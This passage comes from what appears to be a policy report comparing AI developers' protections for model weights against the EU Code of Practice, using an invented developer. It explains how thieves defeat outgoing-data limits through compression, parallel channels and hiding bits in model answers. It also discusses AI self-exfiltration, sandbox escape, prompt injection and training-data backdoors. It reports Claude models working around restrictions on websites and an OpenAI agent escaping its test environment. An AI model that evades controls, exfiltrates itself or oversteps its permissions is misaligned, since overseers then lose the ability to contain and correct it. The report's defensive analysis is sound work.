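Both companies only partly meet the first objective because they describe controls on people in much more detail than controls on programs. Anthropic's commitment is stronger because automatic expiry removes a forgotten permission long before a six-monthly check would. OpenAI does not say how often "regular" means.

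Anthropic requires extra reviews for some code changes, cryptographic signatures on all of them, and a designated team for critical parts of the code. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes. This saves time but introduces a risk that Thiergart and colleagues mention, which is that an attacker could write code meant to mislead the reviewing model.

Anthropic's limits on outgoing data received only a partial grade against the earlier objective, which is to prevent copying. The objective here is to reduce a risk, and even a preliminary limit does that. OpenAI's wording could mean a cap on the number of requests rather than the volume of data, which would slow a thief less reliably.

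Neither company publishes how many people have non-hardened access. Anthropic still gets a match on the fourth objective because the Code allows substitutes and requiring a second approval makes one stolen account much less useful. Anthropic had all these measures before the Code appeared. OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework are vague on all four objectives, as they are on the six in Appendix 4.2. The other five companies again have no grades.

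### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Two-party control stops people who request access to the weights, but not an attacker who has taken over the software that serves customers, because that software already has the weights in memory. Limits on outgoing bandwidth are meant to address this case. They rely on the size of the weights, the one thing that makes weights easier to protect than passwords or emails.

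The next table extends the illustrative calculation for Alder's one-terabyte model (one trillion parameters at one byte each) to slower connections. The last two columns show the times if the thief first compresses the weights.

| Limit on outgoing data | Uncompressed | Compressed 8 times | Compressed 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 100 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.8 hours | 27 minutes |
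| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days | 44 hours |

At the slowest speed, an uncompressed transfer would take three months, which gives Alder's security team that long to notice it. To finish in that time, the thief would have to use the whole connection, which would cut off paying customers. Using only part of it would take even longer. A very slow theft may not be worth the trouble, because the model could be out of date by the time the transfer finishes.

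Anthropic called its limits more experimental than the other controls. Setting them up forced it to work out how data leaves its systems, which helped it detect intrusions. If unusual traffic suggests a theft, its systems can block the transfer. In its announcement of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic promised to keep improving the limits. It has not published a figure for them, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the table it is closest to.

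A strict limit on the rate of outgoing data also limits how many customers a company can serve. If each token (a word or piece of a word) takes 16 bits to send, and each customer receives 50 tokens a second, a connection of 1 megabit per second can serve 1,250 customers at once. That might be enough for a model that only Alder's researchers use, but not for a popular product.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes a partial solution. The developer puts copies of a weaker model, which it can risk losing, both inside and outside the protected data centre. The strong model writes each answer inside, and the data centre sends out only the information that the weaker model needs to reconstruct it. In the optimistic case this takes 0.1 bits per token, so Alder's slow connection could serve 200,000 customers. The post calls its compression estimate radically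 uncertain. It gives about a 25% chance that upload limits can cheaply force thieves to get past a data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance that they are at least a useful line of defence.

### What defeats a limit

Compression is the most direct way around a limit. Companies already compress models to make them run faster, but a thief can compress a model much further because the stolen copy doesn't have to work until the thief has repaired it. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter. After they retrained it on about 0.01% as much data as its developer had used, its accuracy on a general knowledge test was only 1.6% lower than the original's.

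Researchers have concluded that thieves could compress weights 16 to 100 times. Those ratios assume weights stored at 16 bits per parameter. Alder's model uses 8 bits, so the equivalent range is 8 to 50 times. The lower figure is better supported. The evidence for the highest ratios is how closely a larger model's compressed weights resembled the originals, rather than a test of a model repaired after compression. Nobody has shown publicly that a frontier model would still work after being compressed this much, but a developer that sets a limit should assume that it might.

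Compressing the weights greatly improves a thief's chances. Brown and colleagues calculate the chance of success as (1 − p)^T, where p is the chance that the defender notices the theft on any given day and T is the number of days it takes. If Alder has a 5% chance of noticing each day and limits outgoing data to 1 megabit per second, a thief who sends the uncompressed weights succeeds less than 1% of the time. Compressing them by a factor of 8 raises this to about 55%, and by a factor of 50 to about 91%.

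An attacker can also get around a rate limit by using several channels at once. If Alder limits each of 10,000 servers to 1 megabit per second, an attacker who controls all of them can send one ten-thousandth of the weights from each and have the whole model in 13 minutes. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined traffic on all routes out of a site, including backup links and administrators' connections. If several sites hold copies, the attacker can take a different part from each.

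The attacker may also be able to raise the limit, because anyone with administrator rights over the software that sets it can change it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it still holds if every other defence fails and nobody notices the intrusion.

A limit on the volume of outgoing data does not stop a thief from hiding weights in normal traffic. When two words would work equally well in a model's answer, compromised software can choose the first to send a 0 or the second to send a 1. The answers look normal, and an accomplice with an ordinary account collects the bits.

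Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, tested a defence against thieves who hide stolen weights in a model's responses. A separate, trusted server repeats the model's calculation with the same random numbers and checks whether the model would have chosen the words in the response. Chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so the check has to tolerate small deviations, and a careful thief can hide a little data in them. On a model with 30 billion parameters, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic. For a one-terabyte model with about a terabyte of traffic a day, the researchers estimate that the defence would lengthen a theft from one day to more than 200. If the thief can compress the weights 8 times, 200 days would fall to 25.

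Redwood Research describes a defense against gradual theft that is easier to implement. A developer can regularly reorder a model's internal units without changing its answers, so that pieces stolen before and after a reordering don't fit together. The thief then has to undo each reordering or start again.

None of these measures helps against someone who physically carries the weights out, and a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket. According to *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, weights can leave a data centre only physically or through its internet connection. Strict limits on data transfers can create new opportunities for physical theft, because the developer still has to move models between sites. The SL5 draft requires transfers over the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, which someone has to guard on the way.

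An attacker who hijacks the developer's servers can also run the model there without monitoring, instead of stealing the weights. Redwood Research considers this probably much less harmful than theft, because the developer can end it by regaining control of the servers.

### When a limit can replace a listed measure

The Code gives rate limiting as an example for the third objective of Appendix 4.3, so a developer that limits outgoing data does not need to argue that the limit is an equivalent substitute. It does need to argue this when it wants to use the limit in place of another measure.

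The strongest case for a strict limit on outgoing data is as a replacement for the alert against copying weights to unmanaged devices. The limit could achieve that objective better, at least for copies sent over a network, but it would not cover an employee who plugs in a drive. The case is much weaker for replacing encryption or confidential computing, which are meant to prevent unauthorised access. A limit on outgoing data does not stop an intruder from reading the weights, altering them or running the model in place.

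To show that a limit prevents theft over the network, Alder would have to show that

M / (c × B) > D

where M is the size of the weights in bits, c is the most that a thief could compress them, B is the combined speed of every route out, and D is the longest time Alder might need to notice a theft and cut the connection. With a limit of 1 megabit per second and compression of 50 times, the left side is 44 hours. An alert that a team answers within a day would be fast enough, but a weekly review of the logs would not.

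Each part of the formula needs its own evidence. For B, Alder could give the AI Office a map of all its outgoing connections, including temporary exceptions, and show that an intruder cannot raise the cap. For c, it could try to compress its own model as far as possible and then repair it, since published results come from much smaller models. For D, it could send out a dummy file of the same size without warning the security team and record how long they take to stop it. The NIST control that Thiergart and colleagues build on already includes regular exfiltration tests.

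Alder would also have to show that its models are much larger than the data it needs to send out. Thiergart and colleagues state that their limit depends on this assumption, and they require other controls where it fails. The assumption could fail for a small but capable model, or for one that produces video. A justification that was sound when Alder launched a model could also become outdated as compression improves, so Alder would need to repeat the calculation whenever it updates its Model Report.

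## Insider threats, human and machine

An employee with permission to use the weights can get past most of the defences described so far, because encryption, access lists and security keys are designed to let that person in. Appendix 4.4 of the *Code of Practice* covers this threat from employees and contractors, and also from AI models that copy their own weights out of the company or sabotage its work. Appendix 4.5 includes a related measure to test whether the protections against human insiders work.

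| Objective | Listed measure in the Code | RAND's list up to SL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Protect weights from insiders who seek access through work | Background checks on people who have or might gain access | Checks on all employees, repeated every six months for those with access |
| Make staff aware of insider threats | Training to recognise and report them | An insider threat programme |
| Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes | None |
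| Reduce the risk of sabotage | Checks of training data for tampering | None |
| Validate the insider measures (Appendix 4.5) | Periodic integrity tests of staff | None before SL4 |

### Vetting, training and integrity tests

The first objective is mainly about people who take a job to get access to the weights. A background check can expose a false identity, an invented CV or an undisclosed second employer, but it can also fail. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, reported that it had unknowingly hired a North Korean software engineer who was using a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check. The company found out when its monitoring software flagged malware on his new laptop.

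A check at hiring also misses anyone who turns dishonest later, perhaps after a quarrel, a debt or an approach from a foreign intelligence service. RAND's six-monthly screening gives the employer more chances to notice such a change. The Code sets no interval, so a company could check each person only once. European developers may be unable to check staff as thoroughly as American ones, because the EU's data protection law restricts employers' use of criminal records.

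The Code's background checks cover fewer people than RAND's, but they also cover people other than the researchers who use the weights. An administrator who can add names to the access list needs a check even if she never opens the weights. Outside evaluators may need one too, because the Code requires signatories to give them adequate access to models "without prejudice" to the objective on background checks.

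Training helps later, when a colleague has started to behave oddly. Suppose Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, has 1,000 employees, two of whom plan to steal its weights. After the training, colleagues report one of the two, and also wrongly report 2% of the other 998, or about 20 people. Alder then has to investigate about 21 people to find one would-be thief, and the other goes unreported. It needs investigators who can do this discreetly and fairly, which is one reason to want a whole insider threat programme, as RAND does, rather than only the training the Code lists.

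Training that teaches staff to suspect anyone who talks to officials could also discourage whistleblowing. Under Measure 8.3 of the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against staff who, on reasonable grounds, give the authorities information about systemic risks. A good course would explain how such a report differs from a leak of weights.

In an integrity test, the company might have someone pose as a recruiter and offer an engineer money for information, or have a colleague ask him to approve an access request without reading it. The test is unlikely to expose a trained spy, who would expect such an offer and might report it quickly to look loyal. It is more useful for checking whether the other measures work. If 20 engineers receive the fake offer and all refuse it but only four report it, the company learns that its training has largely failed.

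### The Linwei Ding case

The US prosecution of Linwei Ding is a real insider case against which to test these measures. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. Prosecutors said he began copying confidential documents about Google's AI chips and supercomputers to a personal cloud account in May 2022, taking thousands of pages over about a year. He also secretly worked with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

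A background check in 2019 would probably have found nothing, because the thefts began three years later. Repeated screening would have had a better chance, since founding a company and pitching it to investors leave traces outside the employer's network.

Training might also have helped. In December 2023, another employee scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to a Google building, making it look as if he was at work while he was in China. An employee trained on why badge records matter might have refused and reported the request.

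According to the indictment, Ding avoided immediate detection by pasting text from Google's files into the notes program on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them. Appendix 4.5 calls for monitoring software on all devices, but such copying is hard for software to recognise as suspicious because employees routinely paste text into notes.

The Code's protections specific to weights would not have applied, because Ding took documents. The drafts of the Code covered some such information as "associated assets", but the final text does not. Limits on outgoing data would not have stopped him either, since documents are tiny compared with the weights of a large model. An engineer who tried to take weights in the same way would have faced more obstacles, including alerts on copying and, at some companies, a second person's approval.

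### What Anthropic changed in May 2025

Anthropic has, unusually, published which insiders it would and would not try to stop. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March, promised controls against "most insider risk" under the ASL-3 security standard. It explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the previous version on 14 May, eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic now promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" from that commitment.

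A "sophisticated" insider here is anyone who has or can request access to systems that process weights, regardless of skill. All other insiders are "basic."

The next table shows how each version of Anthropic's policy would apply to four people at Alder if Alder had adopted it, and compares the results with the Code's rule on background checks.

| Employee | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 | Background check under the Code |
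|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant with no access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered | Not required |
| Researcher who can request four hours of access | Covered | Excluded | Required |
| Administrator with permanent access | Covered | Excluded | Required |
| Administrator working for a highly sophisticated foreign intelligence service | Excluded | Excluded | Required |

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. On weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft, so the few employees who might be able to steal a model would not change the risk much. On automated research, it thought the main danger was that AI systems would sabotage the company from inside, which generally does not require stealing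 weights.

Critics replied that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. Their activity is then hard to distinguish from the employee's, so a company that cannot stop an employee with access may also fail to stop a gang that has hijacked the account. Anthropic still promised to stop organised cybercrime groups.

Two-party approval answers part of this objection, because Anthropic applied it to any employee who needed the weights, including those the policy had just excluded. Anthropic's practice therefore went further than its commitment on insiders, but outsiders can hold the company only to the commitment. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could have weakened this control on employees with access without breaking that commitment.

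The critics also thought Anthropic had defined the danger too narrowly. Someone might steal a model to sell it or catch up with Anthropic, and copies could then spread to people who want weapons. A rival with weaker safety measures could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. The ASL-3 standard had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, so the exclusion applied to models much stronger than Claude Opus 4.

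Anthropic did not explain which systems "process" weights, so nobody outside the company knew how many people the new wording excluded. One critic later wrote that hundreds of people, some of them outside Anthropic, had the opportunity and a motive to obtain the weights. Excluding insiders may also have weakened an informal check on the company. Employees who understand security can judge the company's protections by considering how easily they could steal the weights themselves, but under version 2.2 the answer no longer affected whether Anthropic was keeping its promise.

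The timing of the change led some critics to suspect that Anthropic's security had not met the earlier standard when the company decided to use ASL-3 for the new model. One possible innocent explanation is that the company had met that standard with temporary measures that were too costly to keep. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, but they could see the change because Anthropic publishes its old policies and logs its revisions.

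Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped both definitions and the list of attackers. Its recommendations to the industry go much further than version 2.1 did. Once AI can dramatically accelerate research, Anthropic wants developers to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use the AI to do catastrophic harm. The controls should apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO".

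At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to search its development records for worrying behaviour by insiders. Unlike the recommendation, this plan does not require the company to show that such insiders would fail.

### Can a Security Goal leave out some insiders?

Measure 6.1 of the Code requires a Security Goal to cover insider threats but doesn't specify which ones. A signatory could argue that this leaves room for exceptions, because no company can stop every insider and Commitment 6 requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable. Anthropic made a similar argument in May 2025.

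The rest of the Code makes it hard for a company to exclude people with access from the threats its Security Goal covers. Appendix 4.4 requires background checks on people who "have or might reasonably obtain" access to unreleased weights, and Appendix 4.3 calls for fewer people to have direct access. Measure 6.2 includes both among the protections that serve the Security Goal. It would be odd for the Code to require these measures and also let a company exclude the same people from the goal.

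An exclusion based on capability, like the one in version 2.1, is easier to defend. A company could promise to stop a disgruntled administrator while admitting that it might not stop one trained and supported by a leading intelligence service. It would still have to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, and a company that expects states to target it would need a plan for insiders backed by a state.

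Anthropic's reasons were about weapons and automated research, and they would also not carry over well to the other risks that the Code covers. A single criminal group with an unguarded model could carry out large-scale cyber-attacks, so the argument that harm requires many users is much weaker there. A goal that used version 2.2's exclusion would probably not satisfy the Code, although the AI Office has not ruled on this. The policy was voluntary and older than the Code, so Anthropic may well have written a different goal for the AI Office.

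### Why the Code counts models as insiders

Developers now use their own models to write code, run experiments and manage servers. A model that does this work has accounts and permissions on the company's network, much as an employee does. Firewalls and phishing filters do little to restrain it because it is already inside.

The Code also requires signatories to consider loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It names self-replication, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals as possible causes. A model that copied its weights to outside hardware could keep running after the developer switched off the original. For this reason the Code treats "(self-)exfiltration" as a serious cybersecurity breach. If such a breach occurs, or the signatory has good reason to suspect one, the signatory must send the AI Office an initial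 report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

A model can be a threat even without goals of its own. An outsider can hide instructions in a web page or document that the model reads during a task, and the model may follow them using its own permissions. The outsider may only need to put text where the model will read it, whereas they would have to find and persuade a human insider.

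Companies can adapt most of their controls on employees to models:

| Control on an employee | Equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Background check | Tests of whether it deceives or sabotages when it has the chance |
| Limited access | Separate permissions for each task, which then expire |
| A second person's approval | Review of risky actions before they take effect |
| Integrity test | A staged opportunity to copy weights or switch off monitoring |

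AI models differ from human insiders in two ways. First, two copies of one model are likely to share the same flaws, whereas two employees who must approve each other's requests may differ in honesty. A person or a different model would therefore be a safer reviewer than a second copy. Second, a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic warns that advanced models might manipulate the evidence developers use to judge them, and it wants very high standards of evidence at that point.

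For self-exfiltration, Appendix 4.4 lists only sandboxes, "such as virtual machines and code execution isolation". Anthropic's recommendations cover more of the table. Once a model has enough access and ability that sabotage is plausible, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that the model will not do serious damage. The argument could draw on code review, monitoring, restricted access and tests of the model's behaviour. At this threshold, Anthropic itself commits to describing its models' capabilities and its monitoring, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy by the think tank GovAI.

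### What a sandbox can and cannot stop

When a model works as an agent, it writes commands and another machine runs them. A sandbox isolates that machine. To copy itself out, a model would have to:

1. reach a machine that holds its weights, or get credentials for one;
2. send the weights past any limit on outgoing data;
3. run them on outside hardware that is powerful enough.

A good sandbox keeps the model from reaching the weights, because the machine that runs the model's commands has no route to them and holds no useful credentials. If the model escapes through a software flaw, limits on outgoing data may still keep it from sending the weights out. Escape is a realistic concern, since an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in the summer of 2026.

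A model cannot do some jobs in a strict sandbox. Suppose Alder asks a model to find out why its servers load weights so slowly. The model needs access to those servers, so Alder has to open the sandbox to the same servers it was meant to protect. Alder could give the model a dummy file of the same size, or have an engineer read each command before running it. Both options reduce the risk, but the second takes much of the time the model was supposed to save.

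On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. None of the incidents involved theft of weights by a person or a model, but they bear on the third objective because a model that works around restrictions on a website might do the same in a badly configured sandbox.

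Suspending internet access removes the most obvious way for a model to escape a test environment. It also makes the tests less realistic, since many customers use the models with internet access. A developer can build imitation websites for its tests, but a model may behave differently if it detects that they are fake.

### Tampering with training data

An insider can harm a model without stealing it, for example by adding documents to the training data that teach the model a hidden response to a chosen phrase. The model behaves normally in tests but misbehaves when someone uses the phrase. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish in response to a chosen phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters.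 Gibberish is fairly harmless, and the researchers did not show that more dangerous behaviour would be as easy to plant.

Alder could guard against tampering by computing a fingerprint of every approved data file and checking it again just before training. This would detect changes made after approval, but not documents that were already bad when Alder approved them, including text an outsider posted online for Alder's web crawler to collect. Alder can search for unusual patterns, but 250 documents are hard to find among many millions.

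The Code's objective covers sabotage of a model's "training and use", but its listed measure covers only training data. An employee or a model could also alter the training code, the scoring of answers during training, or the software that serves customers. To guard against this, a developer would need code review and signed changes as well as checks on its data. Anthropic has published controls of that kind since May 2025.

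### How the companies compare

All eight companies in this comparison have made at least one public promise about insiders. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, they committed to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights. The promise does not specify any safeguards, so by itself it is graded "vague" on the first objective and does not address the others.

| Objective | Anthropic's public statements | Anthropic | Each of the other seven |
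|---|---|---|---|
| Background checks | Controls against "basic insider risk" (2025) | Vague | Vague |
| Training on insider threats | General security training for all staff | Partial | — |
| Sandboxes against self-exfiltration | No live internet access in internal evaluations (2026) | Partial | — |
| Protection against sabotage | AI search of development records for suspect training data, planned for January 2027 | Partial | — |
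| Integrity tests | — | — | — |

A dash means no grade. The grades for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Mistral and xAI are minimums, because they rest on the Seoul promise alone and a company's own framework may contain further commitments. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a heading for insider threats, and Google's use of RAND's SL3 implies that it aims to stop insiders. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework could also raise the company's grades.

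Anthropic and OpenAI both cite ISO 27001, a security standard whose catalogue of controls includes staff screening. This suggests that they do some vetting, but each company decides how thorough its vetting is, so citing the standard does not raise either company's grade above "vague". Anthropic also required partners that host its models to have "insider threat protections", again without describing them.

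Anthropic's two partial grades on sandboxes and sabotage rest on statements from 2026. The first covers only evaluations, and a suspension can end at any time. The second describes a system Anthropic had not yet finished, though its scope is unusually wide. The company plans to look for training processes and data that conflict with its constitution, the public document describing how Claude should behave. This could catch a saboteur whose changes leave every file technically valid.

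Companies have a good reason to keep the details of integrity tests secret, since a test works only if the employee does not expect it. That reason hardly applies to background checks, because applicants know about them. A company would reveal very little by publishing who has to pass a check and how often it repeats the checks.

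## Testing whether the security works

Integrity tests check a company's measures against insiders. The other six objectives in Appendix 4.5 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* cover the rest of its security. They are meant to give a signatory "assurance" that its measures meet its Security Goal, so a company that promises to stop organised criminals has to test its measures against what they can do.

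| Aim | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Have outsiders validate the security | Frequent reviews by an accredited third party | Regular independent reviews "as appropriate", if internal expertise is inadequate |
| Test access to networks and buildings | Frequent red-teaming | Frequent red-teaming "as appropriate" |
| Test software | Competitive bug bounties | Competitive bug bounties for public-facing systems "as appropriate" |
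| Hear about flaws from outsiders | Secure channels | Secure channels |
| Detect suspicious activity | Two kinds of detection tool on all devices and network components | One or both kinds on all networks and devices |
| Respond to attacks | A security team | A security team |

### What a simulated attack can show

Red-teaming here means a simulated attack on a company's networks or buildings. AI companies also use the term for attempts to make a model misbehave, which do not test whether anyone can steal the weights.

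Alder, the invented developer from earlier sections, could run such a test like this:

1. It puts a dummy file the size of its weights in the same storage as the real ones.
2. It gives the testers something a real attacker might already have, such as an employee's password.
3. The testers try to send the file out of the company. One of them also tries to get into the data centre by posing as a repair technician.
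4. Afterwards, Alder compares the testers' notes with its own logs to see which steps raised an alert and how quickly anyone reacted.

If the testers get the file out, Alder knows that a similar attacker could probably steal the weights. If they fail, Alder learns much less, because, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a real state attacker might succeed where a realistic simulation has failed, and stronger attackers are harder and more expensive to simulate.

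A few failed attempts are also weak statistical evidence. If five independent attempts all fail, the chance that any one attempt succeeds could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level, because five failures in a row would then happen about 5% of the time (0.55^5 ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that its defences stop at least 95% of attempts, Alder would need 59 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to attackers no better than the testers. Red-teaming is therefore much better at finding gaps, which is part of the Code's objective, than at proving that none are left.

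### Flaws, alerts and responses

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who find and report flaws. The Code's bounty provision covers only public-facing systems, such as a login page or the interface through which customers use a model. Weights should not be reachable from these systems, so a bounty mostly tests the outermost defences. The rewards also have to compete with what criminals and brokers pay for the same flaws.

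A reporting channel is cheaper and serves people who come across a flaw but aren't seeking a reward. It can be as simple as a secure web form, with someone on the security team reading the submissions every day. But researchers may hesitate to use it because they fear being sued or having their accounts closed. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to retaliate against people who test systems in good faith and report what they find. The Code's listed measure does not include such a promise.

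The Code names two kinds of detection tool. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software runs on a laptop or server and monitors what programs do there. An intrusion detection system (IDS) usually monitors network traffic. The second draft required both, but the final text requires EDR "and/or" IDS, so either one is enough. This matters because each tool can detect some activity that the other misses. A printer or network switch usually cannot run EDR software, but an IDS can monitor its traffic. An IDS can inspect little of what is inside encrypted traffic, but EDR software can monitor the program that sends it.

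EDR software also creates a risk, because it needs extensive rights over every machine it protects. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was an accident, but an attacker who took over such a supplier could reach every server that runs its software, including those that hold model weights.

The security team then has to respond to the alerts. The Code calls for a "timely" response but sets no time limit. If Alder has 10,000 laptops and servers and each raises a false alarm every 50 days, the team gets 200 false alarms a day. At 15 minutes each, checking them takes 50 hours, a full day's work for more than six people. That workload is another reason to let software block suspicious transfers before people investigate them.

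### When the Code requires an outside reviewer

The Code now makes outside reviews an objective only if a company's own expertise is inadequate, and even then the listed measure applies only "as appropriate". It does not require outsiders to do the red-teaming either, so a company with a skilled security team could do all of its testing itself.

The condition has a reasonable basis, since a frontier developer may employ better security engineers than any firm it could hire, and every outsider who studies its defences could leak details of them. But the developer makes the first judgement about its own expertise, and if its security team is weak, it may not know.

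Expertise is only one reason to bring in outsiders. Brundage and colleagues note that outside testers can find critical flaws that highly qualified internal teams have missed. Employees may also be under pressure to approve their own company's work. The paper cites Boeing, which had come to certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX itself before two crashes killed 346 people. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure" from management.

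The Code is stricter about outside tests of how dangerous a model is. Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory must have independent evaluators run these tests unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified. A signatory that cannot find anyone must have started searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The drafters could have used the same rule for security, so that a company could go without outside review if it could not find a suitable reviewer, but not simply because it trusted its own staff.

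### What ISO 27001 and SOC 2 establish

Companies often cite outside audits, namely ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports, as evidence of good security. American accounting firms write SOC 2 reports about a service company's controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

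| | ISO 27001 | SOC 2 Type II |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines the scope | The company | The company |
| Who chooses the controls | The company, after its own risk assessment and a comparison with a list of 93 | The company, to meet published criteria |
| What the auditor samples | Documents, records, sites and interviews | Records of individual events, such as the approval of new accounts |
| Result | A three-year certificate, with yearly checks | An opinion and a list of the failures found, usually confidential |

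Neither result shows that a company can stop a given class of attacker, partly because an audit may not cover all of the company's systems. Alder could have an auditor examine the service its customers use and leave out the cluster where it trains its models. The certificate would be genuine, but it would not cover the cluster, where a thief could find the newest weights. Brundage and colleagues warn more generally that a company can protect its public product well while leaving its training systems and stored weights exposed. They add that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier AI companies.

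Sampling is another reason. Suppose Alder granted access to its weights 400 times last year, and eight of those grants lacked the required second approval. An auditor who checks 25 grants at random has about a 59% chance of missing all eight. A sample that size is enough to show that the control usually works, but an attacker may need only one exception.

The auditor compares the company's practice with controls the company chose, and neither audit requires anyone to attack the system. Two companies can therefore both pass even if one could stop a criminal gang and the other could stop only an amateur. The audits are better evidence of whether a company follows routine practices, such as promptly closing the accounts of people who leave. This matters because thieves often use forgotten accounts.

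OpenAI describes its security programme as "aligned with" ISO 27001 and three related standards, and supported by SOC 2 Type II audits. The three cover cloud services, personal data in public clouds, and privacy, so two of them are mainly about people's data rather than weights. OpenAI's framework mentions certification only for ISO 27001, which Anthropic also cites. Neither company's policy specifies whether the audits cover the systems that store and train its models.

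### How the companies compare

The last column of the table below covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Mistral and xAI. As in the previous section, their grades are minimums based on the promises made in Seoul in 2024. All eight companies also promised there to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. A dash means no grade.

| Objective | OpenAI | Grade | Anthropic | Grade | Each of the other six |
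|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External review | ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II audits, "external assessments" | Partial | ISO 27001; audits planned in 2025 | Partial | — |
| Red-teaming | Red-teaming and penetration testing; buildings not mentioned | Partial | Attacks by outside experts, planned in 2025 | Partial | — |
| Bug bounties | Public programme since 2023 | Match | Bounties for jailbreaks | Vague | Vague |
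| Reporting channels | "vulnerability disclosure programs" | Match | Public disclosure policy | Match | Vague |
| Detection tools | Continuous monitoring; tools and coverage not specified | Partial | Monitoring of outgoing data | Partial | — |
| Response team | Round-the-clock incident response | Match | Systems that can block a suspected theft | Partial | — |

Anthropic's grade on bug bounties is low because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions bounties only for finding jailbreaks, which someone who has stolen the weights does not need. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework could raise this grade and others.

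OpenAI has given the clearest disclosure of an outside test. In March 2025 it announced that SpecterOps, an American security firm, would continuously simulate attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. It did not say in the announcement whether the testers would try to steal model weights. OpenAI also raised the top reward in its bug bounty programme from $20,000 to $100,000. The company now states in its framework that "independent assessments validate effectiveness", but does not describe what any of them found.

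Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy no longer requires the company to plan attacks by outside experts, as its 2025 policy did.

### Does Anthropic's external review cover security?

Version 3.0 introduced outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Each report must describe the security measures for the models it covers and discuss how well they work, so the reviews cover security as the reports describe it. The reviewers have 30 days to comment publicly on whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree with it, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

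Anthropic does not promise the reviewers access to its networks, buildings or security logs. If a Risk Report states that every request for the weights needs a second approval, a reviewer can ask whether that is enough but may be unable to check that it happens.

The reviewers may not be security specialists either. The policy requires them to have significant expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, but not in computer security. METR, which has seen an unredacted Risk Report, fits that description well. A penetration tester would be a natural addition to the review, and the policy doesn't rule this out.

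The rules on independence are fairly strict. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of the policy still has a section on external review.

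About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a separate outside review of its compliance with the policy. The review covers whether the company followed the main procedures, not the outcomes. For example, the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time, but not that its security would prevent someone from stealing the weights.

### A proposal for deeper audits

Brundage and colleagues propose audits that go further than either certificates or reviews of a company's own reports. Auditors would use non-public information to check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The risks they would examine include weight theft, misuse, unintended model behaviour, and harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

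The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, not how strong the company's security is. For example, an auditor could conclude with high confidence in an AAL-3 audit that a company has reached only SL2 on RAND's scale.

The paper describes the levels in general terms, so the third column below is an inference about what they would mean for weights.

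| Level | Time and access | What it could establish about weight security | Estimated annual or one-off cost | Expected to be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
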